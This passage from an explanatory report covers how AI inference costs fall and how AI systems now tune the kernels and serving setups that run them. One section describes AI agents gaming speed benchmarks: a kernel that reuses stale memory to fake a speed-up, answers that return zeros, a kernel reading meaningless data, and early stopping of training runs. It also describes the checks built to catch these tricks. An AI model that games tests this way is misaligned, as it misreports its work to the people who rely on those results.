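| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 10 |

A pass of the large model can't produce more than 1/(1 − a) tokens on average, where a is the chance that it accepts a drafted token, however long the draft is. Raising that limit requires a draft model that better predicts the large model's output, and a better draft model is usually slower.

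Results vary widely. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, tested two-token drafts on a small Gemma 4 model serving one user at a time. Each pass produced about 2.4 to 2.6 tokens, and output was 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast. But *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) found an average acceptance rate of only 0.54 when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the work of drafting cancelled the gain.

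The benefit also shrinks on busy servers, where batching already keeps the arithmetic units occupied. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that the speed-up on two kinds of Nvidia chip fell as the batch grew and eventually became a slowdown, even with one drafted token. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that larger models lose the benefit sooner. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan and K., 2026) found that recent mixture-of-experts models gain more at small batch sizes than earlier theory predicted. Several drafted tokens can call on more experts than one token would, which limits the speed-up, but the paper found that they often use the same experts.

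DeepSeek's latest system estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and checks fewer of them when the servers are busy. Refinements like this make the method useful more often, but they don't change its maximum gain.

### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

Distillation can produce a model that needs much less compute, because the small model learns from a stronger one instead of discovering good answers itself. In the version DeepSeek uses, the small model, or student, writes its own answer. At each token, the stronger model, or teacher, supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This gives the student far more information than a score for the final answer would.

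DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 teacher models. A teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student, because a model trained specifically for mathematics or coding can be the best teacher in its field. V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has nearly three times as many parameters, scored 62.7%. Distillation explains only part of this improvement, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the training data. The company attributes nearly all the gains in post-training to better tasks and training environments.

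Developers can also train a model to use fewer tokens for reasoning. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, DeepSeek subtracts a penalty for length:

penalty = min(C, k(b) × reasoning tokens / L)

L is a reference length and C is the maximum penalty. The user's effort setting, b, runs from 1 to 100. Because k(b) shrinks exponentially as b rises, the model learns to reason longer at higher settings.

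Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came in the lower part of that range, and settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. A user who had always chosen the maximum could therefore halve the bill with little loss of quality, but could not repeat the saving.

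Better models can also reach the same score with less reasoning. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini on FrontierMath with about an eighth of the tokens. These savings are limited because the model still has to write the answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,000-token program, removing all the reasoning would cut token use tenfold at most, and would probably make the program worse.

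### How much room is left

Some of these gains can be made only once. A developer who has moved from eight bits to four, or removed a cache, can't make the same saving again. Other gains, such as those from better draft models and shorter reasoning, come gradually. Distillation depends on first having a better teacher model.

| Technique | Gain so far | Room left | Can developers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
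| Lower precision | 16 bits to 4, nearly fourfold less memory | At most fourfold, down to 1 bit | Twice more at most |
| Mixture of experts | About 3% of parameters active per token | Perhaps twofold less arithmetic | Gradually, until data movement dominates |
| Sparse attention and cache compression | 437-fold smaller cache at DeepSeek | About a fifth of arithmetic at very long contexts, plus some memory | Mostly used up in the most efficient models |
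| Speculative decoding | About twofold for a single user | Perhaps another twofold for a single user, little on a busy server | Gradually |
| Shorter reasoning | About half the tokens for slightly lower scores | Varies by task, with the answer's length as a floor | Gradually |
| Distillation | Hard to separate from better data | No fixed ceiling for reasoning, but one for facts | Each time a better teacher appears |

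The largest remaining gains in the table from precision, mixture of experts and speculative decoding multiply to sixteenfold. By a rough calculation, these known techniques could therefore sustain threefold gains a year for about two and a half years. Sixteenfold is generous, because the gains don't apply to the same bottleneck and speculative decoding does little for a busy server. But many models are well behind DeepSeek's on cache size, so the average provider has more room to improve than the leader. To sustain the pace for longer, developers would need new techniques or ever more capable small models.

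### Is "algorithmic progress" one thing?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the usual term for these gains groups together different things. He starts from three well-known estimates that seem to agree. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* put the gain in inference at threefold. Byrnes thinks the first two estimates are misleading and the third is right, but that the gain it measures comes mostly from distillation.

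Byrnes divides progress into five kinds. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he estimates have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That excludes the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts accounts for two- or threefold of the total. The second is the set of innovations that made long contexts practical. The third is optimisation for particular chips and models, including quantisation and speculative decoding. It might yield a 20-fold gain over a careless first version, but it has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The fifth covers changes such as training models to reason or use images, which Byrnes doesn't count as efficiency.

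His case against the training estimates relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the overall gain to innovations that help more as training runs get bigger.

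Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the Transformer's efficiency advantage over its predecessor is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as it was at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted it in 2018 and then only built bigger models, the usual method would credit them with a further tenfold algorithmic gain, although nobody had improved the algorithm. The extra efficiency would have come from spending more on computing.

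Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. If the company counts the new chips as growth in computing and the restored utilisation as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, it counts part of the same improvement twice. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected utilisation figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that they had stayed between 30% and 55%, which fits this account.

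The same commenter objected that the tests covered only six innovations, while recent models use dozens, and that Muon, an omitted training method, roughly doubles efficiency on its own. Byrnes's post originally put the gain in the core algorithm at three- to fivefold, and he raised it to tenfold after such comments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts part of Byrnes's point about terms. He calls "algorithmic progress" a misnomer because it includes better data.

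Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (sixfold), better learning algorithms (fivefold), optimisation (2.5-fold) and better data (eightfold). These figures are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, so they show only that his account is possible.

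### Does his account fit the measured trend?

Distillation may keep lowering costs after developers first adopt it. A commenter argued that from then on, small models should improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling, because a better teacher model allows a smaller student. If one developer distils an older Claude Opus model into 100 billion parameters, another might use the same method to distil a newer one into 40 billion and get the same score.

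If he is right, costs should fall fastest just after the best models reach a new level, when models at that level can still be made much smaller. Roodman and Bye found this pattern but attributed it to early price premiums, and prices alone can't separate the two explanations.

Other evidence suggests that distillation isn't the main cause. If Microsoft's reported 1.9-fold yearly gain from software alone is typical, software accounts for more than half of a threefold annual improvement on a logarithmic scale, leaving about 1.6-fold for smaller models and everything else. One company's figure isn't conclusive, and Microsoft may have started from inefficient software. But DeepSeek also made its cache hundreds of times smaller through design changes that don't depend on a teacher model.

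The steady trend is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks. A series of one-time gains can produce a smooth line for years, as long as a new one arrives when the last runs out. The measurements of inference costs cover only about three years, which is too short to test whether new gains will reliably keep arriving. Byrnes's account also implies that the price of older abilities would soon fall more slowly if the best models stopped improving, but nobody can test that while those models are still improving.

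Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* interprets the training results more cautiously, as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress. Gains that depended on growing computing budgets can still continue if the budgets keep growing. For inference, extrapolating for a year or two seems reasonable, because known techniques can still deliver further gains and better teacher models keep arriving. At threefold a year, extrapolating for ten years would mean a 59,000-fold gain, which none of the known techniques could supply.

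### How small can a capable model be?

Distillation would reach a hard limit if a model needed a minimum number of parameters to do a job. The best evidence for such a minimum concerns facts. A model can work out a multiplication, but it has to memorize when an obscure journal was founded. Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. If a model stores 2 bits per parameter, a billion such dates would need at least 4.5 billion parameters, however good the training.

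Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, with a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been 1.3 points a month if the parameters needed for knowledge had fallen as fast as those needed for general ability, which earlier research found halve every three and a half months. For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted knowledge better than the number of active parameters.

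DeepSeek's results before post-training fit this pattern closely. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, DeepSeek reports 30.1% for V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and 55.2% for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale of model size gives about 40% for V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and scored 42.3%. Yet V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on two coding tests, so its training improved coding much more than recall.

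The limit on how many facts a model can store matters less if the model can look them up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8% without tools, while Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3%. With tools, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%. Searching uses extra tokens, but it means a model doesn't need to store every fact it might use.

Storing facts needn't add much arithmetic, either. V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which the system can keep in ordinary server memory and read a few entries at a time. If facts require a minimum number of parameters, that minimum therefore limits how far storage can shrink, but storing parameters costs much less than running all of them for every token.

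It is harder to establish whether small models are brittle. DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash in eight agent setups with different instructions and tools, and its DeepSWE scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%. The model works in unfamiliar setups, but the choice of setup noticeably affects its scores. Without the same test on larger models, we can't tell whether their scores would vary less.

V4.1-Flash falls behind Opus 5 on harder tasks. It slightly outscored Opus 5 on DeepSWE and on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. But on the much harder version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, it scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek attributes the gap to tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. V4.1-Flash still improved on DeepSeek's earlier models. V4-Flash had scored 7.0% and V4-Pro 12.4%, so V4.1-Flash scored two and a half times as high as V4-Pro at a third of its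 size.

These results don't reveal a minimum model size for reasoning. Li's bound applies only to facts, and small models keep reaching scores that recently required much larger ones. But they may need more tokens to do it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller of its two models came close to the larger one on reasoning when it had a larger thinking budget. The extra tokens offset part of the saving from using a smaller model.

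## How much are AI systems already improving their own efficiency?

AI models now do some of the engineering that makes them cheaper to run. In the largest published result, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had cut the cost of serving users by 20%, mainly by rewriting low-level code. At the recent pace of decline, costs would fall that much in one to two and a half months. Tests outside the company show that the gain depends heavily on how well the code has already been tuned. Models from early 2025 could double the speed of code that nobody had tuned, but much newer ones gained only 1% to 1.5% on code that experts had spent two years improving.

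### Why this work suits AI

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation of a model on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A fast kernel splits the work evenly among the chip's many cores and, above all, accesses memory as little as possible.

Suppose a model applies three simple operations in a row to a gigabyte of numbers, on a chip that can move 8 terabytes a second. Three separate kernels would each read a gigabyte and write a gigabyte, moving 6 gigabytes in 0.75 milliseconds. A single "fused" kernel reads the numbers once, does all three calculations and writes the result once. It moves 2 gigabytes in 0.25 milliseconds, so it is three times as fast even though the arithmetic is the same.

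Few engineers are good at optimizing kernels, but the task suits an AI agent because the feedback is fast and clear. The agent writes a new version of the kernel, runs it on the same inputs as the old one, checks that the outputs match and compares the times. It can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a study from early 2025, most models got 300 attempts at each task, and their results were still improving after 200.

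Because AI attempts are cheap, they also make it worth tuning programs that no company would pay an expert to improve. Human specialists often cost thousands of dollars for each of these programs, called kernels. METR calculated that using OpenAI's small o3-mini model to tune a program would save more than it cost if the program ran for more than 27 hours on one H100 chip.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol changed at OpenAI

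OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used its flagship model to work on the system that serves GPT-5.6 to users. The model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol looked for calculations in the kernels that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It then rewrote the production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages that OpenAI maintains and had trained the model to use. OpenAI says the model did this autonomously, and credits its kernel work, including the rewrite, with the 20% cut in serving costs.

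GPT-5.6 Sol also redesigned its own draft model, the small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check in speculative decoding. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then launched the training run and monitored it, intervening when hardware failed or training became unstable. Token-generation efficiency rose by more than 15%.

In speculative decoding, a 15% gain can come from a new draft model that predicts the large model only slightly better, as long as it is no slower than the old one. With five drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, the formula gives 3.69 tokens per pass of the large model. Raising the chance to 86% gives 4.25, which is 15% more.

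OpenAI gives no figures for the model's other two jobs. One was load balancing, or spreading requests so that some chips don't sit idle while others have a queue. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed real traffic, found imbalances that engineers had missed and tested new routing rules. OpenAI says load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" its costs.

The other was choosing the settings for serving, such as the batch size, how to divide the model among chips and how to manage the KV cache. The best settings for short questions differ from those for long documents, and there are too many combinations for engineers to test, so they had relied on rules of thumb. The model generated and tested settings for each kind of workload.

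### How large is a 20% saving?

If the same output costs 20% less, a dollar buys 1/0.8, or 1.25 times as much. When costs fall r-fold a year, the time it takes to gain a factor of 1.25 is

months = 12 × ln(1.25)/ln(r)

A 1.25-fold gain takes 2.4 months at the threefold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms. It takes 1.2 months if the total cost of a fixed score falls tenfold a year, which is within the range of estimates. Microsoft's 1.9-fold yearly gain from software alone is a closer comparison, and at that rate it takes about four months.

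The better draft model adds to this, but OpenAI doesn't say how much it lowers costs. If the two gains were separate and the full 15% applied to everything OpenAI serves, the combined gain would be 1.44-fold, or four months of the threefold trend. The real figure is probably lower, since a draft model doesn't speed up prefill and helps less on busy servers.

OpenAI also doesn't say how long the kernel work took. A 1.25-fold gain every month would compound to almost 15-fold a year, faster than the whole trend. A single 1.25-fold gain over a year would be about a fifth of a threefold gain on a logarithmic scale. The company doesn't give the date or system it measured the 20% against, or say how much of the saving its engineers would have found anyway. The figure is therefore not enough to tell whether AI has sped up improvement or taken over work that people used to do.

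Unlike most claims in this field, though, the result refers to the cost of the whole service. A kernel that runs ten times as fast in a test may make little difference to a company's spending if the chip rarely runs it.

### Earlier systems at Google and Meta

Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, illustrates that gap between one kernel and a whole system. Gemini models propose changes to a program, software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which freed about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

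Meta's KernelEvolve works in a similar way on the models that choose advertisements. Clark explains in *Import AI 439* that an engineer describes the kernel they need, and several language models write candidates. Software then tests these and saves the good ones in a database that improves later prompts. Meta reported speed-ups over its existing code of 1.25x for one search operation, 4.6x for the attention step of a small Llama model and 17x for an operation on Meta's own chips.

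The existing code in these comparisons was written in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building models, which runs on many chips but isn't tuned for each one. Meta found that KernelEvolve's kernels were about as fast as those its engineers had written by hand. The system mainly saved labour, cutting development time from weeks to hours. Meta runs hundreds of models on chips from Nvidia, AMD and its own designers, so it could never have tuned every combination by hand.

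METR's 2025 study has the same limitation. METR adapted KernelBench, a public set of tasks in which a model must speed up PyTorch code without changing its output, by dropping 45 flawed tasks and adding 14 based on recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3. The best results from any model on each task averaged a 2.01-fold speed-up, and the largest was 30-fold. In the original KernelBench tests, models had far fewer attempts and simpler supporting software, and their average speed-up was only 1.05-fold.

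But the starting code was simple and ran on a single chip, while a large AI company starts from kernels that its engineers have already tuned. METR estimated that leading companies spend about five engineer-years optimising inference for each new model design. METR's agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel by human experts, and failed to adapt it to new constraints.

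Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's o1 solved 4% of the hardest KernelBench tasks in early 2025, and Clark reports that KernelEvolve later passed all 250 tasks in the benchmark's three main levels. The second figure counts kernels that produced correct output, which weren't necessarily fast.

### How a kernel can fake a speed-up

An agent rewarded for faster times sometimes finds a way to fool the test. The best-known case is a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in February 2025 in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). It used several language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, and combined the best kernels over many rounds. Sakana advertised speed-ups of 10- to 100-fold.

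An outside programmer then tested some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in how the test used memory. A kernel can cheat this way with almost no code:

1. The test runs the original program and leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory.
2. The new kernel asks for space to store its own answer and happens to receive the same block of memory.
3. The kernel does nothing, so the old answer is still there.
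4. The test reads that block, finds the correct answer and records a run time close to zero.

Sakana apologised and said it would revise its results. Its statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, added that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. METR had removed one suspiciously fast result from its own study, attributing it to the same memory problem.

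Sakana's typical speed-ups were always much smaller than the ones it advertised. Lange and colleagues report a median speed-up of 1.34-fold over ordinary PyTorch across all 250 tasks. They acknowledge the memory exploit but still list some speed-ups of 50-fold or more. Speed-ups that large can be real. For example, one of those tasks multiplies a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal line. The original code does the full multiplication, so a kernel that skips the zeros avoids nearly all the work, but any competent engineer would have made that change.

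Some tasks also make cheating easy. KernelBench accepts an answer if each number is within 0.01 of the correct one, so if all the correct numbers are smaller than 0.01, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros. Another task averages the output of softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the average depends only on the length of the list, and a kernel can return it without using the input values. METR removed both kinds of task.

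Other tricks don't involve the numbers. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes models that wrote a CUDA kernel but never called it, or that passed the work to an existing library. In January 2026, an agent built by the start-up Wafer produced a kernel that seemed to be 104 times as fast as the original. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel was reading meaningless data from memory and still passed the company's checks. Wafer caught the problem by adding a check that the kernel gives the same output each time.

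Engineers can catch many false results by calculating the shortest time a kernel could take. If it has to read a gigabyte from memory and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second, it can't finish in less than 0.125 milliseconds. A faster time means it skipped part of the work. Testers can also overwrite the memory before each run, vary the inputs and keep some tests hidden from the agent. *KernelBench v0.1* includes guidance on judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible, and OpenAI released a tool called FpSan that helps check the kernels GPT-5.6 Sol writes.

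These checks make the later company results more credible than Sakana's, but they also add to the work of producing AI-written code. A slightly wrong kernel could degrade a model's answers without causing an obvious failure, and testing one operation to a tolerance of 0.01 wouldn't show how errors build up over dozens of layers.

### Can agents improve code that experts have already tuned?

In July 2026 METR published a way to compare agents with people on problems that people had already worked on for years. It measures an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

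The idea depends on agents running out of things to try sooner than people do. METR had seen this pattern in earlier tests. Its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found that two models from 2024 each beat all nine human experts on a kernel task, but across the whole set of research tasks, people gained more from extra time and overtook the best agents when they had eight hours. Running an agent twice doesn't help much if it finds the same improvements both times.

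METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. The contest tests training efficiency, so it is only indirect evidence about inference, but it requires similar skills and has an equally clear score.

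To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than what the contributors reported. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

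An agent's expenditure horizon, h, is then the point where

improvement in % = h/$2,500

METR started its agents from the contest's 78th record, gave them 32 chips for experiments and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

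The two older models had been selecting versions that were faster only by chance. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep one that benefited from this variation. If the random variation is 0.3% and an agent tries 100 versions that are no better than the original, the best will look about 0.75% faster by chance. METR therefore ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. Averaging 40 runs would reduce a variation of 0.3% to about 0.05%.

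The best two models made small gains. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, equivalent to one or two human contributions. At METR's estimated rate, people would make training about 4% faster for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to accept.

He was most impressed by GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which it worked out by studying its own timing logs. He described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs" and expected them to be less useful for other models. Some were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the model being trained first reached the accuracy target. Agents had tried worse tricks in earlier versions of the test, so METR took over timing the runs and calculating the accuracy.

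The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks the $2,500 estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. One contributor said he had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking about and discussing the contest, which METR didn't count. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours per record and roughly doubles the cost of each. The agents would then look like better value, but their total gain would still be 1% to 1.5%.

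Other features of the study may also make agents look less capable than they are. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR believes better software around the agents would have reduced waste, though it doubts this would have raised the maximum speed-up much. The starting code already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The agents also worked alone, while in practice an engineer can suggest ideas and reject bad ones.

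Differences in the code and the models may help explain why OpenAI gained 20% while METR's agents gained 1.5%. The speedrun is one short program that 38 contributors had already improved dozens of times. OpenAI's serving system has many kernels, runs on several kinds of chip and has to change with each new model, so it probably has far more code that nobody has had time to tune. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than the models METR tested, and it had specific training in writing kernels.

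### Have newer models done better?

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three among 18 models, which made 153 runs on a separate version of the contest. This version focuses on the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights. The paper measures how much of the gap between a starting program and the best human result each model closes.

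| Model | Gap closed in the first 24 hours | Best result | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

In a day, Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study, and it kept improving for more than a week. By the end it had run 811 experiments and lowered the score 17% from the starting point, compared with 21% for the human record.

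That is a large advance, but it doesn't mean Fable 5 would have an expenditure horizon many times longer. The results don't include the cost of the runs or of the human work. The models were also catching up with a result people had already achieved, and none beat it. Some may have been trained on text describing the human improvements. METR found this problem when it started agents from an old speedrun record and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed applying "known speedrun improvements". To avoid it, METR used a record recent enough that the models' training data didn't include any later improvements.

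Better models also help people speed up AI training. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compared two AI models, the total benefit over working without AI could be larger.

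Progress is less clear on work that has no simple score. METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful.

Faster kernels and new forms of sparse attention both contribute to efficiency. An agent can check a faster kernel by itself, because the kernel must give the same output as before in less time. Designing a new form of sparse attention means deciding what a model can safely ignore, and the effects of a poor choice may show up only after an expensive training run, on tasks that nobody thought to test.

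## Could AI-made efficiency gains feed on themselves?

If a model needs less compute to run, its developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for further savings. Efficiency gains could therefore feed on themselves. This loop could speed up or fade, depending on how quickly new improvements get harder to find and how heavily the research relies on chips for experiments. Some published estimates imply that it would speed up, and others that it would fade. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question because it is little evidence of how much compute the models need to run.

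### The feedback argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI can do the research that makes AI software more efficient.
2. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI.
3. More copies find more improvements.
4. Improvements don't get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows.

AI already does some of this research, though it is weaker at work that has no simple score. The second premise is close to arithmetic. The third is only partly true, because agents working side by side often find the same things. The fourth is the hardest to judge. Economists have a standard equation for it:

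growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvement, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, A, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β). Researchers usually compare the two exponents using the ratio r = λ/β. Each gain makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, and the growth rate falls if r is below 1. When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

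For example, a 1.25-fold gain gives the company 25% more AI researchers. If r is 0.83, the next gain of the same size requires 31% more work, so it takes longer than the first did. If r is 1.44, the next gain requires only 17% more work, so it takes less time.

The table shows how this compounds if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 1.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | Total time for a 32-fold gain |
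|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 192 months | 31 years |
| 0.83 | 14 months | 16 months | 21 months | 6.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.44 | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |

At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. Real software would reach its limits first, so the equation can describe only the early part of the process.

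An r below 1 hasn't stopped progress in the past, because the number of human researchers kept growing. An r below 1 matters here because, in this argument, the extra researchers come only from efficiency gains.

### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They counted every 99 points of its playing-strength rating as a doubling of efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform. For the other four kinds, they had only an average rate of improvement, and measured research effort by the number of authors who had published on the subject.

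| Software | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The range for Stockfish is calculated from the paper's standard error. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are poor. Erdil and colleagues started from a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, then assumed hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

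The estimate depends as much on the method as on the data. A common shortcut divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish, this is 55% a year divided by 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model.

Forethought has published two papers on the scenario in which AI takes over all AI research. In the first, Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden then modelled the initial jump in speed, r and the distance to the limits of software. But they note that both papers draw heavily on the 2024 estimates, so neither provides independent evidence that r is above 1.

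Estimates of r for language models depend on how fast their software is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of improvement across the whole training process from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort grew threefold a year, the shortcut would put r at 1.1 for the low estimate and 2.1 for the high one.

### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

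*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the loop into two parts. Efficiency gains let AI do more work per chip on research tasks it can already handle, while capability gains let it take on tasks that only people could do before. If AI gains no new capability, the tasks left to people slow down the research as a whole, but if capability grows without efficiency gains, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

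If AI can do a share α of research tasks, unlimited efficiency would multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to sustain itself. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that drew values from these uncertain estimates.

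The odds that AI-made efficiency gains become self-sustaining are about even, and they depend mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, which is the quantity this field measures worst. The loop never became self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

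### The main objection: research needs experiments

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers, but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. A million copies of an AI system could propose new forms of sparse attention, but someone would still have to train models to find out which forms work.

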